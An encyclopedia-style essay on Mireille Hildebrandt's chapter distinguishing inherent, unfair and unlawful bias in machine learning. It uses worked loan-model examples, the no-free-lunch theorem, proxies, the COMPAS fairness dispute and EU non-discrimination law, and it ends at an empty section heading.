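# Mireille Hildebrandt on bias and the framing powers of machine learning

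## The chapter, its author and the three kinds of bias

"The Issue of Bias: The Framing Powers of Machine Learning" is a book chapter by the Dutch lawyer and philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt about what it means to call a machine learning system biased. Machine learning builds a mathematical function from data, so that a computer can map inputs to outputs without hand-written rules. Hildebrandt distinguishes three kinds of bias: the selectivity that any learning system needs to work, results that people find unfair, and results that break the law. The "framing" in the title refers to how designers' choices determine what a system can register and therefore what it can output.

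The chapter appeared in August 2021 in *Machines We Trust: Perspectives on Dependable AI*, a short MIT Press volume edited by Marcello Pelillo and Teresa Scantamburlo. According to the publisher's description on MIT Press Bookstore's page for *Machines We Trust*, the volume is about how to design AI that humans can trust, especially in areas such as law enforcement and hiring. In the table of contents from Penguin Random House's *Machines We Trust* (2021), Hildebrandt's chapter is the fourth and opens a part called "Issues", ahead of chapters on inscrutable decision rules, unintended consequences and prediction. She addresses which kinds of bias a machine learning system can have. Politi (2022), in *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, a review of the volume, writes that she "provides a taxonomy" of them. Politi gives the chapter only that sentence and spends most of the review on medical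 and robotic AI, so the review is good evidence of what sort of chapter this is but not of whether the taxonomy is sound.

Hildebrandt has worked in both law and computer science, the fields that the chapter brings together. Her official biography, LSTS's *Mireille Hildebrandt*, lists a research professorship on "Interfacing Law and Technology" at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and a part-time chair at the computing institute of Radboud University Nijmegen's science faculty. With a grant from the European Research Council, she also led COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law"), a project on what happens to law when courts, lawyers and governments rely on computation. According to the project report, CORDIS's *Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law*, the team published one vocabulary that explains computer science to lawyers and another that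 explains legal concepts to developers. CORDIS also lists among the project's publications the chapter on bias, a word that both professions use often but seldom in the same sense.

### One word, several meanings

In everyday speech, a biased person is prejudiced, or at least leans to one side. Statisticians use the word for a systematic deviation from a target. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased in this sense, which need not involve wronging anyone. Lawyers tend to hear the word as an accusation of discrimination. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, add a sense in which bias is a useful tendency. Autocorrect favours "the" over "teh", and it would be worthless if it treated the two as equally likely. Emory and Grossman also mention a narrow technical use, in which a "bias" is one of the numbers inside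 a model that help set its thresholds.

Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, object to the habit of treating "bias" and "fairness" as opposites, because the contrast implies that an unbiased model must be fair. Suppose a statistician reports that she has removed the bias from a bank's credit model. She may mean only that the share of borrowers the model predicts will default now matches the share who do. A lawyer may take her to mean that the model no longer discriminates, which is a different claim and may be false.

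One remedy is to keep "bias" for facts and use another word for value judgements. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a monograph on search and recommendation, uses "bias" for a systematic departure from an intended target and "fairness" for the moral, legal and ethical questions. This distinction depends on everybody agreeing what the target is. A credit model that correctly predicts that poorer people default more often has not departed from its target if the target is the world as it is, but perhaps it has if the target is the world as it ought to be. *Bias does not equal bias*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, reserves the term "societal bias" for data that correctly depict existing inequalities.

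Emory and Grossman are mistaken when they write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. They define statistical bias in terms of inaccuracy, so their claim would mean that an accurate model cannot discriminate. Hildebrandt (2021) describes a case that counts against this claim in *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason*, an essay from the same year as the chapter. If people in low-income neighbourhoods die younger on average, an insurer that charges them more for life cover is relying on a true generalisation. But a resident who lives to ninety has still paid too much, and if the higher prices fall mainly on people of colour, the insurer may also have a legal problem. Hildebrandt's classification of bias allows for a model that is both accurate and discriminatory.

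### A model that screens loan applicants

The three kinds of bias are easier to see in an example, here with invented figures. A bank wants a model to decide which applicants should get a loan. The bank has records of 1,000 past loans, which show each borrower's monthly income, years at the current address, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Income and years at the address are the *features*, the inputs that the model uses. Whether the borrower repaid or defaulted is the *label*, the answer the model should learn to predict. The bank sets aside 200 records as *test data* and uses the other 800 as *training data*, the examples from which the model learns.

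COHUBICOL's *Data-driven*, part of the project's vocabulary for lawyers, defines machine learning as approximating a function that maps the input to the labels. But which function? The bank's developers have to say in advance what sort they will consider. Suppose they settle on a simple score:

score = (w₁ × income in thousands of euros) + (w₂ × years at address) + b

The model approves anyone whose score is zero or more. Each choice of w₁, w₂ and b gives a different function, and together these functions make up the *hypothesis space*, the set from which the learner may choose. The number b is the "bias" in a narrow technical sense unrelated to prejudice. Training means searching this space for the function that best fits the 800 examples.

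Suppose the search ends with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = −8. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and has lived at the same address for four years scores 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 and gets the loan. Another applicant with the same income who moved a year ago scores 6 + 1 − 8 = −1 and is refused. On a graph of income against years at the address, a straight line separates the people the bank accepts from those it refuses. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, calls such a line a decision boundary in its glossary, which also uses loan applicants as the example.

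The developers then test the model on the 200 records they did not use to train it. Of these borrowers, 160 repaid and 40 defaulted. The model would have approved 150 of them, of whom 135 repaid, and refused 50, of whom 25 would have repaid. It is therefore right in 160 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy is a *performance metric*, a number that sums up how well a model does, but it is a poor one here because a bank that approved every applicant would also be right 160 times. Precision, the share of approved borrowers who repay, is 90% for the model and 80% for approving everyone. But recall, the share of good borrowers whom the bank approves, is about 84% for the model and 100% for approving everyone, so somebody has to decide which metric counts.

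The bank's records also don't directly show who is creditworthy. They contain income, years at an address and a record of default, which stand in for creditworthiness. Hildebrandt calls such stand-ins *proxies*. In the 2021 essay she explains that computational systems cannot work with a concept like "health" and need discrete variables in its place, such as a preformatted list of conditions. The bank's records also cover only people to whom it lent money in the past, so its own earlier decisions about whom to trust have already filtered the data. Drawing conclusions from data that have already passed through some selection is called survivorship bias, one of the data fallacies that Hildebrandt (2023) reproduces in *Sustainable Software*, a set of keynote slides for computer scientists.

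The loan model is what Hildebrandt calls a *data-driven* system, one that learns from training data. In a *code-driven* system, such as a legal expert system or software that encodes legislation, programmers write the rules themselves. A code-driven version of the loan model might refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. An applicant could then ask who chose 40%, and why. In the data-driven version, nobody chose 2 as the weight on income. It resulted from the 800 records and the developers' decisions about features, labels and the shape of the function. Many real systems are hybrids, as Hildebrandt notes in the slides. The bank might use the learned score and add a hand-written rule that no one under eighteen may borrow. Her three kinds of bias concern the learned part.

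### The three kinds of bias

Hildebrandt's distinction comes down to three definitions:

- *Inherent bias* is the selectivity that any learning system needs in order to generalise from the examples it has seen to cases it has not.
- *Unfair bias* is a skew in a system's results to which people object on moral grounds, whether or not the law forbids it.
- *Unlawful bias* is a skew in a system's results that amounts to discrimination prohibited by law.

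In the loan model, the inherent bias lies in what the developers left out. The model can use only two facts about a person and can combine them only by weighted addition. It cannot learn a rule that counts a recent move against someone on a low income but not against someone on a high one, because no function in its hypothesis space has that form. The developers could choose a richer space, but they would still have to choose one. Computer scientists call this kind of restriction inductive bias, which *Why we need biased AI* (2022) describes as a constraint on the hypothesis space. Hildebrandt also calls it productive, because without it the model would have no basis for predicting anything about a new applicant.

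Suppose a nurse on temporary contracts has repaid every debt she ever had. She moves whenever a contract ends, so she never scores well on years at address, and the bank turns her down. Many people would think this unfair, but the law will probably not help her, since moving house is not a protected ground (a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids unequal treatment). Hildebrandt's own example of a troubling but usually lawful skew is the higher insurance premium for people on low incomes.

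Unlawful bias could arise if landlords in the bank's city tend to give members of one ethnic minority short leases. These applicants would move more often than others, and the model would refuse them far more often. If the bank cannot justify using years at address, the refusals may amount to prohibited discrimination, even though ethnic origin is not among the model's features and the developers may never have thought about it.

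All three examples involve the same feature, and a single refusal can show every kind of bias at once. Hildebrandt explains how the three kinds relate in the abstract of "The framing powers of ML", a seminar she gave in 2021 for a research collaboration on algorithmic fairness. The abstract, on the website of LSTS, her research group in Brussels, describes machine learning as a series of design decisions, each of which "both enables and restricts the output". It presents the inherent bias as productive and places it in the development of a system, while the unfair and unlawful bias arise "in subsequent applications". The bank's developers build in the inherent bias when they pick two features and a weighted sum. Whether anyone suffers an unfair or unlawful refusal depends on what the bank then does with the scores, and to whom. The nurse would have little reason to complain if the bank used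 them only to decide which customers should get a reminder letter.

The terms shift a little in the 2023 slides, where the middle category is "ethical bias" and Hildebrandt calls it inevitable. She writes that design decisions are "neither good nor bad, but never neutral" and that they affect how a system treats people and what options it offers them, which may result in unfairness. Design decisions therefore always have consequences for people, but need not make a model unfair. She ends the slide by asking who defines what counts as unfair, and does not answer the question there.

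Inherent bias alone therefore does not prove unfairness. Emory and Grossman illustrate this with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who slips it into a game is cheating, but pupils are not cheating if they build the same die for a classroom challenge in which the teacher rewards sixes and allows any method. Emory and Grossman attribute the difference to purpose, transparency and alignment with legitimate goals. These criteria work well enough for dice, but they would not settle whether a bank's bias is unfair, because a lender that openly announced worse terms for an ethnic minority would still be breaking the law.

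The nurse's refusal is arguably unfair but probably lawful. Bias can also be unlawful even when some people consider it fair. Suppose the bank adds sex as a feature, finds that women in its records repaid slightly more often, and lets the model give every woman a small bonus, which improves its predictions. Some customers, including men, might regard this as sensible pricing of risk. But sex is a protected ground, and in the 2021 essay Hildebrandt treats using such a variable to discriminate as direct discrimination, which the law prohibits however well the variable predicts.

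## Why Hildebrandt holds that every learning system is biased

Hildebrandt argues that every learning system is biased because past examples never settle which general rule is correct. A system can therefore predict something new only if it favours some rules over others. People choose the data, labels, goals and metrics that determine which rules it favours. Each system therefore frames what it registers, and this limits what it can do. Most of this argument appears in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), a law journal article in which Hildebrandt attacks the idea that machine learning is "agnostic", meaning untouched by human bias and its designers' choices.

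### Examples never settle the rule

Suppose the bank simplifies its records to three yes/no facts about each borrower: whether she earns more than €3,000 a month, whether she has lived at the same address for three years, and whether she has a savings account. Three yes/no answers give 2³ = 8 types of applicant. The bank has lent to five of these types and knows how the loans to each type turned out.

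| Income over €3,000 | Three years at address | Savings account | Bank's record | Income rule | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | repaid | repays | repays |
| yes | yes | no | repaid | repays | repays |
| yes | no | yes | repaid | repays | repays |
| no | yes | no | defaulted | defaults | defaults |
| no | no | no | defaulted | defaults | defaults |
| yes | no | no | none | repays | defaults |
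| no | yes | yes | none | defaults | repays |
| no | no | yes | none | defaults | defaults |

The income rule predicts repayment for anyone who earns more than €3,000. The counting rule predicts it for anyone with at least two yeses. Both match all five records, but they disagree about a well-paid applicant who has just moved and has no savings account, and the records can't show which is right. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from the eight types to "repays" or "defaults". The five records rule out all but eight, one for each way of assigning outcomes to the three types that don't appear in the records. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) point out in *Bias in Machine Learning* that with unrestricted functions of numerical features, infinitely many functions fit any data set perfectly, and most of them are useless because they only memorise it.

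Hildebrandt next draws on Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist whose textbook has a passage on "the futility of bias-free learning". Mitchell argues that a learner without prior assumptions has "no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". For example, if the bank's learner keeps all eight surviving functions and lets them vote on the applicant who has just moved, four predict repayment and four predict default.

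Mitchell defines inductive bias as the set of assumptions that, added to the data, would turn the learner's guess into a deduction. If the bank assumes that a single feature decides who repays, that feature must be income, because the five records rule out the address and the savings account. If it assumes instead that only the number of yeses matters, the counting rule follows, because in the records two yeses are enough and one is not. The bank needs some assumption of this sort before it can say anything about the three missing types.

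### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, generalizes the tied vote. The bank's three missing types could turn out in eight ways. Each type repays in four of these cases and defaults in the other four, so whatever a learner predicts for that type, it is right four times. Over all eight cases, every learner therefore gets 12 of its 24 predictions right, or 50%, the same as the average for tossing a coin. The income rule is right about all three types in one case and wrong about all three in another, and so is the counting rule, though in different cases.

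This result depends on giving all eight cases equal weight. The philosopher Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint from December 2025, calls that assumption question-begging, because it amounts to assuming a world where nothing can be learned. Even a modest belief about lending is enough to make the two rules perform differently. If the bank assumes that an extra yes never makes repayment less likely, it can exclude the two cases in which people with only a savings account repay while people with a savings account and a long-standing address default. Over the remaining six cases, the counting rule gets 11 of 18 predictions right, or 61%, and the income rule gets 9, or 50%.

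So the theorem does not show that all learners are equally good at lending or that experience is useless, and it has no bearing on fairness. A weaker version, which does not require the equal weights, is that for every learner there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly. Hildebrandt's argument needs only this weaker version. She claims no more than that in her 2019 article, where she explains the theorem as meaning that optimising an algorithm for one task never guarantees success on new data.

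In *Speaking Law to Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (2019), a set of keynote slides, she goes further than the theorem does, citing Wolpert for the claim that the hypothesis space is "by definition limited". The bank could keep all 256 functions in its hypothesis space and rank them, for instance from simple to complicated. Its inductive bias would then lie in the ranking. This distinction matters for large neural networks, which can represent an enormous range of functions. Hildebrandt asks in her 2023 slides how Mitchell's point carries over to deep learning and language models. Part of the answer, according to Sterkenburg, is that the bias in such networks seems to come from the procedure that adjusts the weights as well as from the network's design.

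### Differences that make a difference

Organisms and people need to select, as machines do. In *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason*, Hildebrandt borrows a description of information from Gregory Bateson, one of the founders of cybernetics, who called it "the difference that makes a difference". An organism could discern endless differences in its surroundings, and it survives by acting on those that matter to it. Hildebrandt calls learning to tell the relevant from the irrelevant a critical sign of life. In the 2019 article she finds a similar idea in Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation, who held that nobody can begin to understand anything without some prejudice, and that this prejudice need not be bad if people are willing to question it. Hildebrandt adds that people who deny having any initial bias will find it hard to tell a bias that fits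 its object from one that doesn't.

The comparison with living beings gives good support to the claim that selection is unavoidable, but it fails to account for who is harmed by mistakes. An animal selects for itself and may die if it gets things wrong. Much of the harm from a bank model's mistakes falls on applicants who would have repaid, even though the model selects for the bank, so it matters who makes the choices.

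### What people choose, and the proxies they use

Mitchell's standard example is a program that learns to play checkers. Its designers give it a task (playing checkers), a performance measure (the percentage of games won) and a source of experience (practice games against itself). They also decide what kind of function it should learn, and choose one that scores board positions because one that picks the best move directly would be hard to learn. The only feedback is still who won, although a player may open well and then lose through a blunder. Hildebrandt concludes that machines cannot learn until somebody defines what counts as an improvement.

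The rules of checkers define winning, but human behaviour has no such rules, so Hildebrandt writes that it is "simply wrong" to assume an ideal function linking its inputs to outputs. This claim is too strong, because statistical learning theory allows two people with identical features to behave differently, and assumes only that all cases come from the same unknown probability distribution. Her better objection, made in both the article and the 2021 essay, is that nobody can train a system on future data, so designers have to assume that the future will resemble the past.

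They must also choose proxies for what they care about. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture* (2022), slides for a conference on AI in finance, Hildebrandt gives an example for each of the main types of machine learning. In one, a developer who wants to improve diagnosis looks for patterns in records of how doctors treated their patients. But doctors document treatment with insurance codes, and often choose a code that gets the treatment paid for. The patterns may therefore reflect billing as much as illness.

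Her example of learning from labels is sentiment analysis, in which people label texts "positive" or "negative" so that a model can learn to do the same. What people say rarely fits either label. Even so, anyone who uses the resulting score as a target may influence what people do.

Hildebrandt's example of a system that learns by pursuing a goal is a self-driving car whose designers set the goal of efficient navigation. Such a car may kill someone by mistaking a pedestrian for a plastic bag. The mistake is one of perception, but the goal also matters, because designers who reward only efficiency penalise the car for braking whenever it is unsure. The 2023 slides add human feedback for language models, where people indicate which outputs a model should avoid or prioritise. Their judgements stand in for good behaviour, and Hildebrandt asks whose values they express.

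*The New 'Methodenstreit' in ML* (2022), slides from a conference on explaining machines, gives a longer list of proxies. Collections of legal texts stand in for the law in force, income for well-being, and citation scores for the quality of research. Hildebrandt also counts the weights inside a neural network as proxies for correlations between variables. This definition is so broad that everything in a computer is a proxy for something, and calling something a proxy is no criticism. More usefully, the slides add that a proxy's relevance depends on its purpose. Income may be a reasonable guide to whether someone can repay a loan but a poor guide to how well her life is going. This makes general-purpose systems especially difficult, because their designers cannot know all the purposes the data will serve.

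These choices give machine learning what Hildebrandt calls its framing powers. In the LSTS seminar abstract she writes that applications "frame whatever they 'perceive'" and thus also their own behaviour. For example, the bank's model has no feature for debt repayment, so it makes no difference to the model that the nurse has repaid every debt she ever had.

### When the proxy replaces the concept

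Hildebrandt's deeper complaint is that people mistake a proxy for the thing it represents. Fairness is too vague to compute, so a team that wants a fair system picks a machine-readable distribution, such as equal approval rates for two groups. The team may eventually treat the equal rates as the reality and "fairness" as a loose word for them. In the finance slides, she calls this an "inversification" of the relation between the proxy and what it represents. She sees the same reversal in behaviourism, the school of psychology that took observable behaviour as basic and treated ordinary concepts as imprecise labels for it.

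Hildebrandt compares a proxy to a map. A map is useful because it leaves things out, as long as its users remember that it does. There are many ways to map the same territory. People who mistake the map for the territory no longer see that somebody chose what to include, or see whose options that choice affects. They also stop debating the consequences, which now seem inevitable.

Hildebrandt raises the reversal as a question and doesn't document a case of it, but her account of "ground truth" in the 2019 article makes it more plausible. Ground truth is the set of answers developers check a system against, such as doctors' diagnoses or people's reports of their own emotions. Developers count the system as right whenever it matches these answers, even though the answers are often contestable. The better the system imitates the experts, the more likely it is to reproduce any bias hidden in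 their judgements. When radiologists disagree about a scan, someone has to settle on one label, and the data may then show no sign of the disagreement.

### Internal metrics and real-world goals

In her 2023 slides, Hildebrandt calls accuracy, precision and recall an internal test. They depend on assumptions built into the training data, the hypothesis space and the feedback. She also wants external validation, which means testing a system against the goals it is supposed to serve. In one of her diagrams, developers start from the goal "do justice". They translate it into a requirement that like cases be treated alike, and then into specifications, such as training a language model on relevant case law. They can verify that the code meets the specifications without knowing whether it does justice.

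The best evidence for the distinction is a medical case that Hildebrandt takes from Rich Caruana and colleagues. Researchers trained a model to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to send to hospital. It scored well on the data but rated patients with asthma, chest pain or recent heart problems as low risk. Doctors saw at once that this was backwards. Hospitals routinely admit such patients, and the treatment may be why they did better than others. The data showed how patients fared with the care they got, but the doctors needed to know how they would fare without it, so more test data of the same kind would have confirmed the mistake.

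Narayanan (2025) also argues, more broadly, in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On this view, researchers need to study both a system and the organisations that use it.

External validation is hard to carry out because, as Hildebrandt insists, real-world data are themselves only a proxy for real-world goals. Any follow-up study would therefore produce another proxy, and no measurement could finally establish that a court's software does justice. But some tests depend less on the choices that went into the model. For example, the bank could lend to a random sample of the people its model refuses and see how many repay. It cannot learn this from its 200 test records, which all come from people it chose to lend to.

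### Do values follow from the need to choose?

A learner's need for assumptions doesn't by itself show that those assumptions express moral or political values, but some philosophers have argued that they must. Sterkenburg examines two of them, Gabbrielle Johnson and Ravit Dotan, and does not discuss Hildebrandt. Dotan starts from the no-free-lunch theorem. If accuracy cannot decide between hypotheses, then any other scientific virtue, such as simplicity, needs a justification that doesn't rest on accuracy. Dotan concludes that values from outside science are natural candidates for that justification.

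Sterkenburg finds this too hasty, since designers can adopt an assumption simply because they believe it is true of the problem at hand. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. They gave it a strong inductive bias by designing it to detect a useful shape anywhere in the image, because a seven is still a seven when it sits a little to the left.

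But Sterkenburg thinks that values did play a part in the digit reader. LeCun's team had to judge whether envelopes from Buffalo were representative enough. They also chose a measure of error that suited their training method, which could not work with a simple count of mistakes. Such choices involve considerations other than truth, and Sterkenburg accepts that they are inevitable. Sterkenburg thinks a close look at how people build these systems shows this better than a general argument from the limits of data.

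This criticism applies less to Hildebrandt than to Dotan, because Hildebrandt relies heavily on the choice of data, labels and goals, where Sterkenburg agrees that values enter. Her weak point is the phrase "never neutral", which she explains by the effects that design decisions have on people. Sterkenburg, following the philosopher Zina Ward, regards it as trivial that choices with practical consequences affect things people value. The design of a bridge isn't neutral in that sense either. The point is still worth making, because people who believe in agnostic machine learning deny it.

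If Andrews (2025) is right in *The Immortal Science of ML*, that belief has survived among scientists. Andrews criticises a "theory-free ideal", in which machine learning can draw conclusions from data without concepts or theory, and uses two case studies to argue that this ideal damages the science that relies on it. This supports Hildebrandt's view that learning requires assumptions, but leaves open whether those assumptions carry values. Ratti comes closer to her view on values in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026). Ratti separates the basic assumption that the world will not change drastically from the further principles that narrow down the hypotheses, and argues that systems built on inductive inferences can be value-laden in unexpected ways.

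### Whether necessity excuses injustice

If every learning system is biased, a bank could answer complaints about its model by saying that bias is unavoidable. This excuse is easier to make when the same word refers to both a technical necessity and an injustice. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) compares two definitions of bias. On the functional account, which Johnson has helped to develop, a bias is whatever leads a system from inconclusive evidence to a definite conclusion. Human vision assumes that light comes from above, which lets people see a shaded circle on a flat page as a bump or a dent. An admissions officer who assumes that women are bad at mathematics also goes beyond the evidence in concluding from an applicant's sex that she is unsuitable.

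Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which makes all bias bad. This rules out the excuse, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a useful inductive bias. The functional definition covers both the eye and the admissions officer, but it cannot explain what is wrong with the officer's bias without a further theory.

Hildebrandt uses the word in a sense close to the functional one, and she offers a functional theory in *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason*. People don't expect plants or elephants to give reasons for how they discriminate, but they do expect awareness and reflection from one another. Survival is too low a standard for a human society, which can survive, and maybe even flourish, while restricting some members' freedom in ways that affront their dignity. A constitutional democracy that takes dignity seriously must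 therefore discriminate in a way that shows equal respect and concern. She wants the same discernment in AI systems that make or support important decisions.

In the example with eight types of applicant, the bank needs some assumption before it can judge the well-paid applicant who has just moved, but it does not need the counting rule, which turns her away. When Hildebrandt calls ethical bias "inevitable" in the 2023 slides, she makes it a little too easy to excuse a particular bias on the grounds that some bias is necessary.

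Hellström and colleagues show that more inductive bias can even mean less unfairness. In their notation, training picks from the hypothesis space, Ω, the function f with the smallest total error:

minimise Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all f in Ω

Here xᵢ stands for the features of person i and yᵢ for the label. Now suppose that the developers first remove from Ω every function that makes mistakes more often about one group than about another. Only functions that meet this condition remain:

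P(f(x) ≠ y | A = 0) = P(f(x) ≠ y | A = 1)

A records which group a person belongs to, and each side gives the probability of a mistake for one group. The smaller space is a stronger inductive bias, and the model chosen from it makes mistakes equally often for both groups. The search is harder to compute, though researchers have found workable approximations. The condition also depends on the quality of the labels. If a bank used its loan officers' past decisions as labels, a model could meet the condition perfectly and still be as biased as the officers were.

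## When bias is unfair and when it is unlawful

Hildebrandt (2020) argues in her textbook, *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*, that people need law because they disagree about what is fair. Moral views about unfairness should stay open to argument, since a view that nobody may question is an ideology. Legal rules against unfairness must be definite enough for people to know in advance what a court will enforce, although lawyers can still dispute how they apply.

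Prices illustrate the difference. Some people think it unfair to charge customers different prices for the same thing, while others defend the practice because it can make things cheaper for people with little money. Hildebrandt replies that in reality poorer people may pay more. Health insurance, for instance, may cost more in low-income neighbourhoods, where residents have more health problems on average. An insurer would call this justified. But the philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be poor could well reject a rule that allows this pricing.

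In *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason*, Hildebrandt traces the disagreement to two kinds of justice. Corrective justice concerns what two parties owe each other, and it allows an insurer to charge more for a higher risk. Distributive justice concerns whether people in similar positions get similar treatment. The insurer may achieve this among its own customers by charging everyone with the same risk the same premium. Across society, though, people with less money end up paying more, which adds to existing inequality.

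The law usually allows it, because poverty is not usually a protected ground. *EU non-discrimination law in the era of artificial intelligence* (Xenidis and Senden, 2020) lists the grounds in EU equality law as sex, race or ethnic origin, disability, age, sexual orientation, and religion or belief, with nationality covered in some cases. Hildebrandt's looser list in the essay includes trade union membership, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive but the equality directives do not cover. The essay does not mention Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which she quotes in her textbook. It prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as" those it names, which include property and social origin. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law, so it offers little help against a private insurer.

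EU law forbids pricing car insurance by sex. European insurers long used sex as an easy proxy for crash risk, but the EU's Court of Justice ended this practice in its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling.

### COMPAS and rival measures of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Courts in several US states consult its scores when they decide on sentencing, parole or release before trial. In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis for fleeing an officer and driving a car used in a shooting. The judge took his high COMPAS risk score into account and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not check the accuracy of a secret program, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other evidence supported it.

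In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, tested the program on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared each defendant's risk category with what the person did over the next two years. Of the people whom COMPAS had flagged as likely to reoffend, 61% did so. For violent crime the figure was only 20%. Hildebrandt's textbook quotes the results by race:

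| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

The top row gives precision, though Hildebrandt takes it to mean that COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups. Accuracy also counts the people whom COMPAS correctly rated low risk, and the table's figures imply an accuracy of about 64% for black defendants and 67% for white ones. So COMPAS was wrong about equally often for both groups, but its mistakes tended to hurt black defendants and favour white ones.

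*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error makes the precision figures too high but has little effect on the other two rows, the ones that support the charge of bias.

The company that makes COMPAS, then called Northpointe and now equivant, rejected the charge. In its *Response to ProPublica*, it objected that the journalists' statistics ignored base rates, the shares of black and white defendants who reoffend. The company's test was "predictive parity", which requires that people flagged as risky reoffend equally often whatever their race. According to Hildebrandt, the company also held that the uneven errors were an unavoidable result of using statistics properly.

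An example shows that the company had a point. Groups A and B have 100 people each. In Group A 50 reoffend, and in Group B 20 do. In both groups, 60% of the people a tool flags reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Reoffenders missed | 20 | 8 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Non-reoffenders not flagged | 30 | 72 |
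| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

A harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in Group B. To see why this has to happen, let r be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The tool correctly flags r(1 − m) of the group. For every correct flag it raises (1 − v)/v false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − r, gives f, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged:

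f = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for two groups but r differs, f must differ too. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in a 2017 paper on COMPAS. It holds whenever a judge or a computer flags some reoffenders and raises some false alarms.

Developers can still choose which kind of equality to give up. They could have the tool flag 40% of non-reoffenders in Group B, as it does in Group A, while still missing 40% of reoffenders. It would then flag 32 non-reoffenders and 12 reoffenders in Group B, so only 27% of the people flagged there would reoffend, against 60% in Group A. Or they could cut the share of non-reoffenders flagged in Group A to 10% and keep precision at 60%. The tool could then flag only twelve or thirteen people in Group A and would miss about 85% of the reoffenders there.

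In the textbook, Hildebrandt writes that developers could train a model to have equal error rates, but the model would then miss more black defendants who will reoffend. She calls this a choice between two kinds of unfairness. Either a black defendant who will not reoffend suffers because other black people have reoffended more often, or a white defendant who will reoffend benefits because other white people have reoffended less often. Statistics can't determine which is worse. In a 2018 interview with UNSW, an Australian university, she had used the word "bug" for the higher scores given to black offenders who do not reoffend. The word is misleading, because the disparity can arise in a program that works as its makers intended.

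The dispute over COMPAS involves only a few of the available measures of fairness. In *On fairness, algorithms and the law*, Corner reports that Hildebrandt told a webinar that computer scientists had found at least 21 ways to define fairness. A system that meets one of these definitions is fair only in that sense.

COMPAS also involves a moral choice that has nothing to do with race: how many harmless people a court may lock up to stop one who would reoffend. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, tested different cut-offs on 1,440 defendants from ProPublica's data. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. If judges jailed everyone with a score of 4 or more, they would wrongly jail 577 people and wrongly release 73. With a cut-off of 7, they would wrongly jail 239 and wrongly release 275. Accuracy was highest with a cut-off of 9, but maximising accuracy means treating both mistakes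 as equally bad, which is a moral judgement. Engel and colleagues want legislatures or courts to make that judgement openly, instead of leaving it to a company.

### Wrong data and accurate data

The arithmetic uses recorded reoffending rates, which count only the people police caught. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the gap between the groups reflects policing. It therefore matters whether a skew in the data is an error or an accurate record of an unequal society, and Paola Lopez bases a classification of bias on this distinction in *Bias does not equal bias*.

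Lopez calls an error "technical bias" if it does not stem from inequality, as when a thermometer next to a heater overstates the temperature of a room. An error that stems from inequality is "socio-technical bias". For example, a US health program estimated patients' medical needs from how much their care had cost. Less money had been spent on black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. "Societal bias" reflects inequality without error. In 2018, Austria's public employment service announced a model that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and deducts points for being a woman. Lopez regards the deduction as a correct, if simplified, record of women's disadvantage in the Austrian labour market.

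Better data could in theory correct the first two kinds, but not the third. Lopez argues that in the Austrian case, the service has to change how it uses the scores. It planned to move the people with the worst chances to outside agencies, with less access to its own support. It could use the same scores to help them first.

Lopez sorts biases by where they come from and Hildebrandt sorts them by what is wrong with them, so the two schemes can be used together. COMPAS is hard to place in Lopez's scheme. Lopez calls it socio-technical because its accuracy varies a great deal by race, but ProPublica's figures don't support that claim. Distorted police records would be a better reason for calling it socio-technical.

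The bigger difference is that Lopez counts an inequality as an undesirable bias only if it follows a protected ground. This avoids choosing a definition of fairness, but Lopez admits that it leaves out poverty. Higher premiums in poor neighbourhoods would count only if they also tracked something like ethnic origin. Under Hildebrandt's category of unfair but lawful bias, people can still object to them.

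### Direct and indirect discrimination

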